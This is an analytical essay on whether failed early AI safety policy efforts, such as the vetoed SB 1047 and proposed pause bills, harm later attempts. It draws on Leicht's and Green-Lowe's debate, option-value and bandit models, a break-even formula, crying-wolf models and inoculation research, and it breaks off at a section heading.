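# Reputational and option costs of failed early AI safety interventions

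## The case that failed early attempts do damage, and the replies

AI safety policy is the effort to reduce serious harm from advanced AI through laws, public institutions, campaigns and company pledges. Most of it dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and politicians began to seek advice on a technology few of them had followed. The dangers that most worried advocates, such as AI helping someone build a pathogen or escaping its operators' control, were still largely in the future. Early proposals therefore asked legislators to act before there was much harm to cite, and several of them failed.

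Suppose a bill that would make AI developers test their most powerful models for such dangers fails in a legislature, and two years later a senator wants to introduce a similar one. She may inherit a drafted text, a list of allies and a public that has heard the idea before, but also opponents who already know one another and colleagues who think the matter is closed. People who want AI made safer disagree about whether the first bill's failure makes her job easier or harder, so some favor pushing for binding rules at the first opportunity and others favor waiting until the danger is easier to see.

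In politics, a failed first attempt can hurt the second, because the people who judge the second have often watched the first. In most practical matters, by contrast, the case for trying early is strong, because people learn things from a trial that they can't learn from analysis. When an engineer loads a cable until it snaps, the next cable is no weaker for it.

### Four kinds of failure and two kinds of cost

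An early attempt, in the sense used here, is a law, campaign, public warning or pledge that someone tries before the danger it addresses is widely visible. It can fail in four ways:

- Opponents defeat it, as when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, in September 2024.
- A later government reverses it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's executive order on AI.
- The people who made a pledge abandon it, as when a company drops a promise to stop training at some level of danger.
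- It takes effect, and most people who follow the subject come to think it a mistake.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example of the last kind in a 2026 working paper on the best time to launch superintelligence. He suggests that if a pause in AI development comes too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when a pause would be useful.

A failed attempt has a reputational cost when it makes people lose belief in an advocate or a cause. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, calls for a pause go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and listeners discount the people who gave the warning. A failed attempt has an option cost when it makes a later attempt less likely or lower in quality. If a push for a pause leads the big AI firms to unite and play down the risk, the next bill faces a united industry even if everyone still trusts its sponsors. Lost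 reputation can also reduce later options, though a new advocate can sometimes take over from a discredited one. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to his scenarios, and he also lists possible gains from failed calls, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative to pausing.

### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht states the worry more fully in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). Leicht, then a doctoral researcher who also worked for the think tank KIRA, wrote this two months after the SB 1047 veto and a month after Trump's election. He described the period since ChatGPT as a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a proposal and political will coincide and a law can pass. He thought advocates had tried to push too much through it. He rightly compared the world with one where they had not tried, and he doubted that all the effort had done much to raise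 the chance of a comprehensive safety law by about 2028. This is one observer's impression, and it rests on four premises.

*Listeners remember a warning and forget its hedges.* Advocates have to describe vividly what could go wrong to win support for something as intrusive as default limits on training runs. Leicht grants that policy organisations usually described each danger as unlikely but worth preparing for. But after some hurried meetings and press coverage, listeners remembered only the dire scenario, and when it didn't happen, they were less inclined to believe the next warning. His example is AI-assisted pathogen design, which advocates liked because it made AI risk tangible. Some decision-makers came away thinking the threat was more urgent than it was. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had relied on the example lost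 credibility. Leicht names no decision-maker and cites no survey, so his account should be weighed as testimony from someone working in the field. The mechanism is still troubling, because advocates can lose credibility this way without saying anything false.

*Rules against future dangers impose burdens now and bring benefits later.* Companies take on reporting duties and paperwork in the first year, but preventing a disaster in the fifth year wins no votes. This explains why early bills are easy to oppose. It does not by itself show that a failed bill has lasting effects, since a bill that never became law imposed no paperwork on anybody. The timing still matters because it gives a large group of people a reason to organise before any group of beneficiaries exists.

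*Alliances make the cause look partisan.* In Europe, safety advocates wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole Act nearly failed at the last minute, they defended it alongside a civil-society coalition that right-wing parties and much of industry disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics present the bill as a way to slow AI adoption for the union's benefit. Leicht admits that this case is less clear-cut, since the bill had earnest supporters across the political spectrum. Support from industry also drew suspicion. Where leading developers favoured the same testing rules as the advocates, critics called the rules regulatory capture.

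*A defeated bill leaves an organised opposition.* The critics of SB 1047 ranged from academics who favour open-source software to companies outside the leading group, and most of them stayed opposed even after its sponsors made real concessions. Leicht suspected that next time they would not need to find each other and would know which attacks work. This is the most specific of his four premises and the easiest to check.

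In February 2025 Leicht restated the case more pessimistically in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, arguing that the successes of 2023 had depended on safety advocates being first. Politicians knew then that they did not understand AI, so experts who could explain it could also advise them about risk. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met safety advocates repeatedly before his government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute and held the first AI Safety Summit. By 2025 politicians thought they knew the subject, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. Republicans saw safety as Biden-era regulation, and Democrats made little effort to defend it. Some of this influence would have been lost anyway, because politicians were always going to learn about AI from somebody. Only the loss caused by the advocates' record in earlier fights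 counts as damage from those fights.

The same essay pointed to low salience, meaning that voters rank AI low among the issues they care about. They tell pollsters that they favour safety rules but leave AI out when asked what matters most to them, so a politician who drops the issue loses little. Leicht's warning also covered small victories. If advocates backed a sprawling state law and it drove a few start-ups out of business, opponents could bring that up in every later debate.

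### The condition, and the alternative

All of this assumes that a better moment will come later. In December 2024 Leicht expected medium-sized harms to raise awareness before the worst ones occurred, and he accepted that his view would be less persuasive if AI became dangerous suddenly, without warning shots. Ten weeks later he was less sure that smaller harms would come first, writing that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly" and that the first serious accident might be a catastrophe. He still advised advocates to put saving political capital above almost everything else, in an essay where he also called waiting for a wake-up call an uncompelling strategy, and he did not resolve the tension between the two.

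Leicht's verdict also depended on what advocates had been trying to do. He thought they should, if anything, have pushed harder if they believed 2023 was their only chance, but had probably moved too fast if they wanted a strong position for later opportunities.

Leicht would have had them build institutions instead. The AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up to study and test advanced models had met far less resistance than binding rules, because they imposed little on anyone. They gathered expertise, and at the next opportunity to make policy, a recommendation from an established government body would carry more weight than an advocate's. But the American institute owed much of its position to Biden's executive order, and he himself saw that the order's unpopularity with the incoming administration put the institute at risk. Institutions are less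 risky to attempt than regulation, but their founders' other efforts can still harm them.

### How the argument changed

In *A Moving Target*, published in July 2025, Leicht gave another reason why people come to regard early laws as mistakes: the technology changes. This happened twice with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first aimed at deployed applications, then added rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers soon began to get much of their improvement from computation at the time of use. Leicht also conceded to the other side that it is poor politics to describe an enormous danger and then ask for a minimal measure, because a politician who takes up an issue wants a solution to match it. He acknowledged that political windows sometimes widen to fit a good proposal.

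Two months later, Leicht warned against building a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he credited the result to public opposition that looked spontaneous. He argued that supporters of the ban could have dismissed this opposition as manufactured if well-funded safety groups had visibly organised it. On this view, a clumsy campaign can undermine public support that arose without it.

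Critics next turned to the call for a pause. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, expected it to fail and leave the politics worse. Moderates who want to regulate AI without seeming hostile to growth can now easily prove it by condemning the pause, which makes similar ideas harder to support. This creates an option cost even without any loss of trust.

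By mid-2026 the argument was barely about timing. Two members of the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, that offered a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and in exchange overrode many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who says he liked the draft, thought it would probably have failed anyway, but he worried about the lesson for the next politician who might offer safety advocates a compromise. The damage in this case comes from how a bill fails, and the advocates cause part of it.

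### The wrong law

Mikhail Samin had raised a different worry in 2023, in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, that advocacy might succeed in getting the wrong law passed. Samin cares most about existential risk, here the chance that AI kills everyone, and he objected to the common tactic of winning rules on nearer problems first, building relationships, and bringing up extinction later.

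In Samin's example, advocates persuade a government that the trouble with AI is bioweapons and "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The government regulates those. Companies spend billions solving them, satisfy the law and go on building more powerful systems. The advocates must then tell the same officials that they had known all along of a larger danger, and that the country still cannot have the benefits it was expecting. Everyone who agreed to the original rules has to agree again, for new reasons, this time with AI companies opposed. Samin added two smaller risks. Talk of dangerous capabilities may tempt governments to acquire them, and advocates who stray outside their expertise may say things that a specialist will dismiss. One campaign group's page predicted that AI-assisted hackers would probably shut down the internet. Samin told the group that a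 security expert would reject the story, and it made changes.

After talking to people in policy, Samin wrote that it might be fine to open with other risks and then talk about extinction, though the same conversations confirmed some of his fears about careless approaches to officials. A later note says that he had changed his mind further and that the essay no longer fully represents his views. The mechanism he described can still be judged separately from his views, and others have since described something similar. Leicht expects that if a pause bill ever passes, it will be because of support from groups worried about jobs and the environment, who could settle for a domestic ban and put off the international treaty. *AI populism's safety problem*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, likewise calls traditional safety concerns a very junior partner in that coalition.

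### The replies

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, answered Leicht by name in May 2025. He granted that when even California will not enact a fairly minimal safety bill, legislators elsewhere may infer that the case for one is weak. But he saw no good alternative to trying, because advocates would look insincere if they warned of disaster for years and never proposed a law, and if they kept quiet they would later have to explain their silence.

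Green-Lowe directly disputed Leicht's argument about organised opposition. Opponents appear after someone introduces a bill, so the bill seems to have created them, but Green-Lowe argued that if it were introduced three years later, they would simply appear then. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs without any AI safety bill. A bill also takes months to pass, while a public relations firm can prepare a campaign in a couple of weeks, so no serious bill could have passed before these companies had time to oppose it.

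This is persuasive about the large companies, but less so about those Leicht had in mind, many of whom were academics and smaller firms with no standing lobby. A professor who has once signed a letter, testified and joined a mailing list is quicker to do it again. The two men's disagreement is also testable. If the amount of opposition is fixed, a second bill should meet about as much as the first did, whereas if Leicht is right, it should meet more, and sooner.

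The two sides disagree less about partisanship than they seem to. Green-Lowe thought that a few hours of training could cure most advocates of partisan habits, and that they should insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorse. He held that this kind of bipartisan advocacy is harmless. But he faulted advocates for going around Congress to get Biden's executive order, which in his opinion gained little safety and made it harder to pass the laws that should have followed. That is an option cost, and the leading critic of the idea concedes it. The two sides still dispute whether advocates can reliably avoid such costs, and Green-Lowe offers mainly his own experience as evidence. He also had a stake in the conclusion, since he wanted donors to double or triple the budgets of groups like his. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and thought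 the ratio should be reversed.

Failed campaigns may also build capacity. Most people who understood the risks of AI well were computer scientists or philosophers, and Green-Lowe compared teaching them politics through white papers to training a paediatrician by having her publish articles. They needed to learn by trying to persuade legislators, organise volunteers and find out which journalists would quote them. Even a failed attempt can make people better at the next one, an idea campaigners call "losing forward". In Leicht's account, the advocates' opponents learn from a defeat, but the advocates mostly do not.

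Some also defend early attempts by appealing to the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. A commenter under Samin's essay wrote in defense of imperfect regulation that somebody must establish that AI is an unsafe industry in need of oversight before anyone can argue about the details. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply from April 2026, makes a similar case for radical demands, arguing that calling for an international pause raises awareness of the risk in general, and with it support for policies well short of a pause.

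Leicht had tried to answer this argument in advance. He argued that a radical group helps moderates when they want a gentler version of the same thing, and he could find no such moderates. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had repudiated the data-centre bill within hours. Those reactions are evidence for his view, but they came in the first week after a single bill appeared, and any shift in the Overton window is likely to take longer.

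The reply also argues that it is oddly precise to picture a movement strong enough to do harm but too weak to get what it wants. Leicht responded beneath it that this seemed plausible to him, because a movement needs little power to wreck its own position but a great deal to steer a broad popular coalition towards an exact and costly policy. I think he has the stronger argument only if the policy must be exact, since someone who would welcome almost any slowdown has much less to fear from a crude one.

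The last reply is that waiting can also do harm. Green-Lowe estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 might produce working regulations by October 2027 if it already had massive support. Without that support, advocates would need perhaps three years to build it, which would push the date to around 2030, later than some forecasts for superintelligence. He added that AI companies might by then be too important to the economy and the armed forces for a government to overrule. This argument doesn't refute any of Leicht's premises, but it counts against waiting, most strongly in the case Leicht exempted, where danger comes fast.

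Some of the disagreement shrinks if preparing a law is treated as a separate choice from trying to pass it. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, observed in late 2025 that political interest in AI safety rises and falls. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends drafting rules for the next rise in interest, while passing what current politics allows and continuing to make the case in public. This approach keeps the benefit of practice and risks fewer visible defeats, but it assumes, as Leicht does, that interest will rise again in time.

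### Evidence that would bear on each premise

The claim that hedges are forgotten can be tested directly. Researchers could warn people of an event that doesn't happen, warn them again, and compare their response with that of people who heard only the second warning. Forecasters of storms and other hazards have in effect run something like this experiment many times. For AI, repeated surveys could show whether trust in safety advocates fell after particular predictions failed to come true.

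If bills make lasting enemies when their burdens arrive before their benefits, then bills with heavy immediate burdens should leave more durable opposition than bills without them. If failed attempts also make the issue partisan, votes and sponsorship should split more sharply along party lines after a failed attempt than before it. The 99 to 1 vote of July 2025 is evidence against a fixed party split, although, as Leicht observes, a mixed coalition can stop a measure more easily than it can pass one.

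Whether a failed bill leaves organised opposition behind can be checked by looking at who opposed the next bill, how quickly, with which arguments, and whether it passed. Inoculation makes an attitude harder to change by first exposing its holder to a weakened argument against it. Laboratory studies of this effect bear on whether people become harder to persuade after they have heard a case lose. The replies need the same kind of evidence. If failure builds capacity, organisations should survive their defeats and grow, and if it widens the Overton window, legislators should start proposing things they used to avoid.

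Historical evidence is the hardest of these records to interpret, because whatever defeated a first bill, such as a hostile president or a rich industry, may also have delayed the second. A long gap after a failed reform could therefore be due to that obstacle rather than to damage from the failure. Comparing attempts that barely lost with attempts that barely won partly solves this problem, because both had similar odds until the vote.

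## Two models of when a failed attempt costs more than waiting

Whether to introduce a bill now or hold it for a better year is a timing decision. Economists developed much of the theory of such decisions in the 1970s, mostly for land and roads. They found that waiting can be very valuable even when acting immediately looks profitable. But this result depends on how the decision-maker learns more, and in politics some things can be learned only by trying.

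### Learning by waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner who can develop or preserve a tract of wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody knows until the start of the second period whether the land will be worth more developed or wild. An owner who waits can then choose the better use, while one who has already built can't go back if preservation turns out to be worth more. This advantage of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Comparing only the average future value of each use leaves it out, because that comparison treats the owner as if she had to choose before she knew. Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking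 risk.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) gave the idea a book-length treatment for business investment. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), uses the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386 in today's money, so the firm should wait. If it had to build today or never, it should build today. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical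 Investment* (1980) gives the general rule that investors should invest only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information it brings.

Some of what an AI safety advocate wants to know will become clear whatever she does. In a few years, for example, she will know whether models can help someone build a pathogen and which party controls the Senate. A law is easier to reverse than a motorway because a legislature can repeal it, but no one can erase legislators' memory of a failed bill.

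### Learning by trying

Other knowledge comes only from starting the project. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992) gives the example of a firm that can spend $1 on a project that will be worth $2.80 when complete. There is an even chance that the $1 will finish the job and an even chance that finishing it will take another $4, and the firm can find out which only by spending the $1. The average cost of finishing is $3, so a firm that commits to finishing loses 20 cents on average. A firm that spends the $1 and gives up if the job needs more gains 40 cents on average.

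Pindyck contrasted this with a project worth $3.20 whose cost is $3 today and will move to $2 or $4 next period, whatever the firm does. Starting now earns 20 cents and waiting earns 60 cents on average. Uncertainty about cost favours waiting here because the firm can learn the cost without acting, whereas in the first case it favours starting because the firm must act to learn.

Statisticians model learning by repeated trial as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and from each pull she gets some money and learns something about that machine. It makes sense to try uncertain machines early, because what she learns will guide every later pull. Legislative work is partly like this, because nobody knows which amendment would win over a hostile committee chair until somebody negotiates with him.

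A failed bill may make the next one less likely to pass, but playing an ordinary slot machine doesn't lower its later payouts. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) studies machines whose average payout can only stay level or fall as the gambler plays them. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, compared payouts that fall with use and payouts that fall with time. They found a single method that does nearly as well as possible when only one of these occurs. When some machines wear out with use and others fade with time, no method does well in the worst case. With payouts between 0 and 1, the gambler can lose about an eighth of a point per round compared with someone who knew the future. A fading machine is worth playing only now, while one that wears out with use keeps its payout until she plays it. Whether she should play the fading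 one first depends on how badly the other will wear out, which she can't yet know.

Advocates may face both problems at once, since political interest in AI can fade by itself and trust in advocates can wear out with use. The theorem concerns the worst case over many rounds, and campaigns do not introduce the same bill hundreds of times. It is still a reason to distrust any general rule about whether to try early or wait, and to assess each opportunity individually.

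### The break-even damage

A model with one attempt now and at most one later is enough to show which chances matter. It needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that an attempt made now succeeds.
- r is the chance that a later attempt succeeds if nobody has tried before.
- q is the chance that no later opportunity comes.
- d is the net fall in r after a failure, meaning the damage minus any capacity that the campaign gained by losing.

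An advocate who waits succeeds only if a later opportunity comes and she then wins, so her chance is (1 − q)r. If she acts now, she wins at once with chance p. If she loses, which has chance 1 − p, a later opportunity may still come, and her chance of winning then is r − d. Acting is better when

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)(r − d) > (1 − q)r

To find the damage at which the two choices are equally good, replace the inequality with an equals sign and divide both sides by 1 − q:

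p/(1 − q) + (1 − p)(r − d) = r

Multiplying out the brackets gives an r on the left that cancels the r on the right, which leaves p/(1 − q) − pr = (1 − p)d. The break-even damage, d*, is therefore

d* = [p/(1 − q) − pr] / (1 − p)

She should try now if a failure would do less damage than this, and otherwise wait. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real bill.

| Chance now (p) | Chance later (r) | Chance of no later opportunity (q) | Break-even damage |
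|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.257 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.178 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.022 |

An attempt with a low chance of success is worth making only if failure would do very little damage to the chance of succeeding later. With a 10% chance now and a 40% chance later, trying is a mistake if failure would push the later chance below about 33%. If the chance now is still 10% but the later chance is 80%, a fall of three percentage points is already too much. With a 30% chance now and a 40% chance later, failure could cut the later chance to about 14% before trying became a mistake. An even chance that no later opportunity will come also makes an unlikely attempt more attractive, because the advocate who waits may be saving her credibility for nothing.

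When p is at least (1 − q)r, acting is at least as good as waiting, even if failure completely ruins the later attempt. With a 10% chance of success now and a 40% chance later, this holds once the chance of no later opportunity reaches 75%. If failure does no net damage, acting is always better in this model because it adds a chance of success without reducing the later one.

Much of the dispute between Leicht and Green-Lowe is about these quantities. Leicht's case for patience depends on r being well above p and d being large, and his exception for sudden danger applies when q is high. Green-Lowe in effect replies that d is small and that r is low or q is high. Each man's advice follows from his assumptions, and the formula doesn't establish whose assumptions are right.

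### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts an early success and a late one as equally valuable. If an early law is worth v times as much as a late one, the term p/(1 − q) becomes vp/(1 − q). For the 10% long shot with a 40% later chance and a certain later opportunity, the break-even damage rises from 0.067 to 0.178 if the early law is worth twice as much, perhaps because the late one might arrive after a disaster. It drops to 0.011 if the early law is clumsy and worth half as much. If the early law is worth less than four-tenths as much, the break-even damage is negative. Trying is then not justified even if failure would do no harm, because success would use up the chance of a better law. This last result assumes that a weak law blocks a stronger one, as Samin feared, and does not hold where a weak law prepares the way for a stronger one.

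A failure may also reveal that the opponents were stronger than anyone knew. Suppose they are equally likely to be weak or strong. Against weak opponents, a bill has a 20% chance now and a 60% chance later. Against strong ones, it has no chance now and a 20% chance later. The averages are 10% and 40%, as before. If the bill fails, it becomes more likely that the opponents are strong, and a well-informed observer should lower the later chance from 40% to about 38% even if the failure did no harm. This drop has to count as part of d, because two attempts against the same strong opponents are worth less than two independent ones. The failure can therefore do only about 4.4 points of real damage, down from 6.7, before waiting becomes the better choice.

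It is not an option cost, though, because the failure revealed an obstacle that already existed. The advocate can also use what she learned to redraft the bill or work on something else, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

That model also assumes a single advocate, but any of a dozen groups can find a sponsor and go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each member of a group wants what is best for everyone, estimates the value of some step with a random error, and can take the step alone. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile. If its true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four people does so is about half. They called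 this the unilateralist's curse. In the case of AI bills, the group that most underestimates d is the most likely to file too soon, and all the other groups share the damage.

The members can protect themselves by pooling what they know, by voting, or by each requiring a larger margin before acting alone. When true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, the best margin is 0.54 for a group of two and about 1 for a group of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that people who allow for the problem in this way largely escape it. Scientists have restrained themselves collectively at least once, when American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA and kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year.

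Where any member can block a step, the same arithmetic leads to too little action, so the curse is not a general argument for doing less. If every prominent safety group can block a compromise bill, the most pessimistic of them will block some good ones. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who defied their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, started much of what we now regard as progress. But they add that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that in more deferential times the curse may have corrected an excess of caution. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another reply, makes their concession its main point.

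The model also assumes independent errors, but AI safety advocates tend to read the same essays and talk to the same people. A lone mistaken bill is therefore less likely than the model implies, but a vote among advocates is also a weaker check.

### What a listener should conclude when nothing happens

The first model takes d as given. Part of d comes from lost reputation, and a second model shows how large that part might be.

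A listener hears someone warn of a 10% risk. She gives even odds to two possibilities: the warner is reliable and the risk really is 10%, or there is no risk. The danger doesn't materialise. This had a 90% chance of happening if the warner was reliable, and was certain if there was no risk. Her confidence that the warner is reliable therefore falls from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47%.

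Now suppose she misheard the warning and remembers it as 90% certain. If the warner were reliable, there would have been only a 10% chance of nothing happening, so she compares 0.05 with 0.5, and her belief that the warner is reliable falls to about 9%. About twenty-two 10% warnings, all heard correctly and followed by nothing, would lower her belief as much. The damage from a failed warning therefore depends heavily on whether Leicht is right that listeners remember the scenario and forget the hedges.

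The blog essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example of the mistake. Some people worried that Russia would escalate if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful weapons. The United States sent HIMARS rockets, ATACMS missiles and F-16 aircraft, no world war followed, and commentators declared the worriers refuted. But a worrier might have put the chance at only 2% each time. If so, a listener who was 50% confident that the worrier was right should still be about 48.5% confident after three deliveries without a world war.

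These figures can be put into the break-even formula under the crude assumption that the chance of passing a later bill moves in proportion to belief in its sponsor. The correctly heard warning would lower a 40% chance to about 38%, which is within the break-even limit even for an attempt with a 10% chance of success. The misheard warning would lower it to about 7%, a drop that exceeds the limit for every case in the table. A new sponsor with no record would lose less, unless legislators judge the whole movement by its best-known forecasts.

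Not every loss of reputation harms society, because if the warner was unreliable, the listener is better off knowing it. But the model leaves out any response to the warning. When people take precautions and the disaster doesn't come, a listener who overlooks the precautions will trust the warner less, even though the warner was right.

### How often to raise the alarm

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argues that if losing a flock to a wolf is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it to prevent one loss. The boy in Aesop's fable lied, but people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who worried openly about something that turned out fine. Grace thinks this makes people who see real risks from AI afraid to speak, as though they could give only one warning. She would prefer detailed, properly scored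 records of what people predicted.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith calculate when the boy in the fable should raise the alarm. Answering a call costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, while losing three sheep at $200 each would cost $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and up to nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

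Roulston and Smith then assume that villagers respond less often when the boy calls on weaker evidence. In their simplest version, the villagers' response rate equals the probability above which he calls, so if he calls whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 30%, they turn out 30% of the time. When turning out is a small burden compared with losing sheep, his best policy is to call only above about 58%, which means he would never mention a 10% risk, however terrible. Roulston and Smith chose this response curve because it made the algebra easy, and they acknowledge that nobody understands the real one well. Finding out how steep it is would require records of actual false alarms.

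A reply beneath Grace's post raises a different problem, which is that the boy and his neighbours may have different stakes. If a lost flock is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for him but only ten times as bad for them, he is right to raise the alarm at a 5% risk, and they are right to stay in bed even if they trust him completely. Much of the resistance to AI safety bills could have the same cause, since companies would pay for testing and voters would wait longer for new products, burdens that advocates mostly don't share. Better forecasting records would not remove this resistance, but less burdensome precautions might, as might rules that put less of the burden on the people whose support a bill needs.

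Trying to preserve credibility also has a downside. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models an adviser who wants the same thing as the person she advises. The listener suspects that she may be one of the biased advisers who always recommend the same course. If she honestly recommends that course, she looks more like one of them, so she has a reason to say the opposite now so that she will be believed later. When she cares enough about being believed later, her advice carries no information, because the listener knows she would give the same advice whatever she believed.

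In Morris's model, the adviser loses standing by recommending the suspect course, even when events prove her right. If listeners doubt only the accuracy of safety advocates' estimates, they will believe the advocates once the danger appears. But if they think the advocates would call for regulation whatever the evidence, they will give them much less credit for having been right.

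## Laboratory experiments on inoculation against persuasion

When a warning fails, listeners may stop trusting the advocate who gave it, but someone else can sometimes take over. The harm would last longer if the failure made people more resistant to the argument itself, whoever makes it. People who first met AI risk through a weak argument would then be harder to persuade with a strong one. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, called inoculation, since 1961.

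### McGuire's theory

The psychologist William McGuire studied what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth often. People have had no reason to defend these beliefs and no practice at it, so a good opposing argument can greatly weaken their belief. McGuire compared such people to a body that has never been exposed to a virus. A vaccine made from a weakened virus prompts the body to build antibodies, and he thought a weakened argument against a belief might prompt people to build defences for it.

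An inoculating message has two parts. *Threat* is the listener's realisation that her belief is open to attack, which motivates her to defend it. A speaker can produce it by warning her that an attack is coming, or just by showing her an argument she did not expect. *Refutation* answers the weak arguments raised in the message, which gives her something to defend the belief with.

In AI policy, the belief under attack might be that new technology usually turns out well without special laws. A weak early argument for AI safety would be the vaccine, and a stronger argument made years later would be the virus.

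McGuire and Papageorgis ran the first experiment in 1961, using four truisms. For some truisms, participants worked through arguments against the belief together with refutations. For others, they saw only supporting arguments or nothing. A few days later, they read a strong attack on each belief. Beliefs held up better when participants had worked through objections and refutations than when they had seen only supporting arguments or nothing.

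### The replication

The 1961 paper reported too few statistics to estimate the size of the effect with confidence. In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment with students at three Dutch universities, after registering their method in advance. The two beliefs they used were that antibiotics have almost always been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is very important.

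The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. One group read essays of 700 to 800 words that raised and then refuted arguments against the two beliefs. Another read essays that only supported the beliefs, and the third read nothing. Everyone then rated each belief from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true). Two to seven days later, they read strong attacks on both beliefs and rated the beliefs again. The results cover 679 students.

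| What students read first | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with refutations | 12.9 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.4 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 13.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The attack moved inoculated students a little over a third less than students who had read nothing. Measured by Cohen's f, inoculation had an advantage of 0.21 over reading nothing and 0.26 over reading supporting arguments, where 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.25 a medium one. But the inoculated students had started lowest, so after the attack they were only 0.6 points above the untreated group on a 15-point scale.

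The results differed by topic. On education, untreated students' scores fell by 3.0 points and inoculated students' scores fell by 1.7. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.4 and 1.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, which McGuire had used sixty years earlier, may no longer have been credible. Antibiotics are the closer parallel to AI because the belief concerns the benefits of a technology.

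Two features of the design limit what advocates can learn from the experiment. The researchers dropped 188 students who rated either belief below 10, so the result describes people who were already fairly sure of both. Also, no group read weak objections without refutations, so the experiment shows that the two together produce resistance, but not whether a poor argument does so by itself. The worry about AI depends on that untested effect.

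### What the wider literature adds

Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis, which Fransen and colleagues used as their benchmark. On average, inoculation again beat both no treatment and supporting arguments, though its advantage over supporting arguments was about half its advantage over no treatment. It worked as well against new arguments as against the ones the inoculation message had refuted. So if critics have convincingly answered an advocate's claim that AI could help someone build a pathogen, listeners may also resist her later claim that AI could escape its operators' control.

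Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, a more recent review, proposes that a message must be threatening enough to make people start defending their view, but that threat beyond this threshold makes little difference. If so, a more frightening early campaign would not necessarily produce more resistance than a milder one.

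Much of the newer research tests inoculation against misinformation, often with games and short videos that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general. Another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found a small improvement in this ability (0.2 standard deviations) and no reliable effect on whether people intended to share false stories.

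These studies measure how well people judge news, so they provide little evidence about resistance to political arguments. They are some evidence against the fear that exposing one bad argument makes people doubt good ones too. An advocate who follows a discredited colleague might still get a fair hearing, as long as listeners can tell their arguments apart.

### Resisting a strong argument

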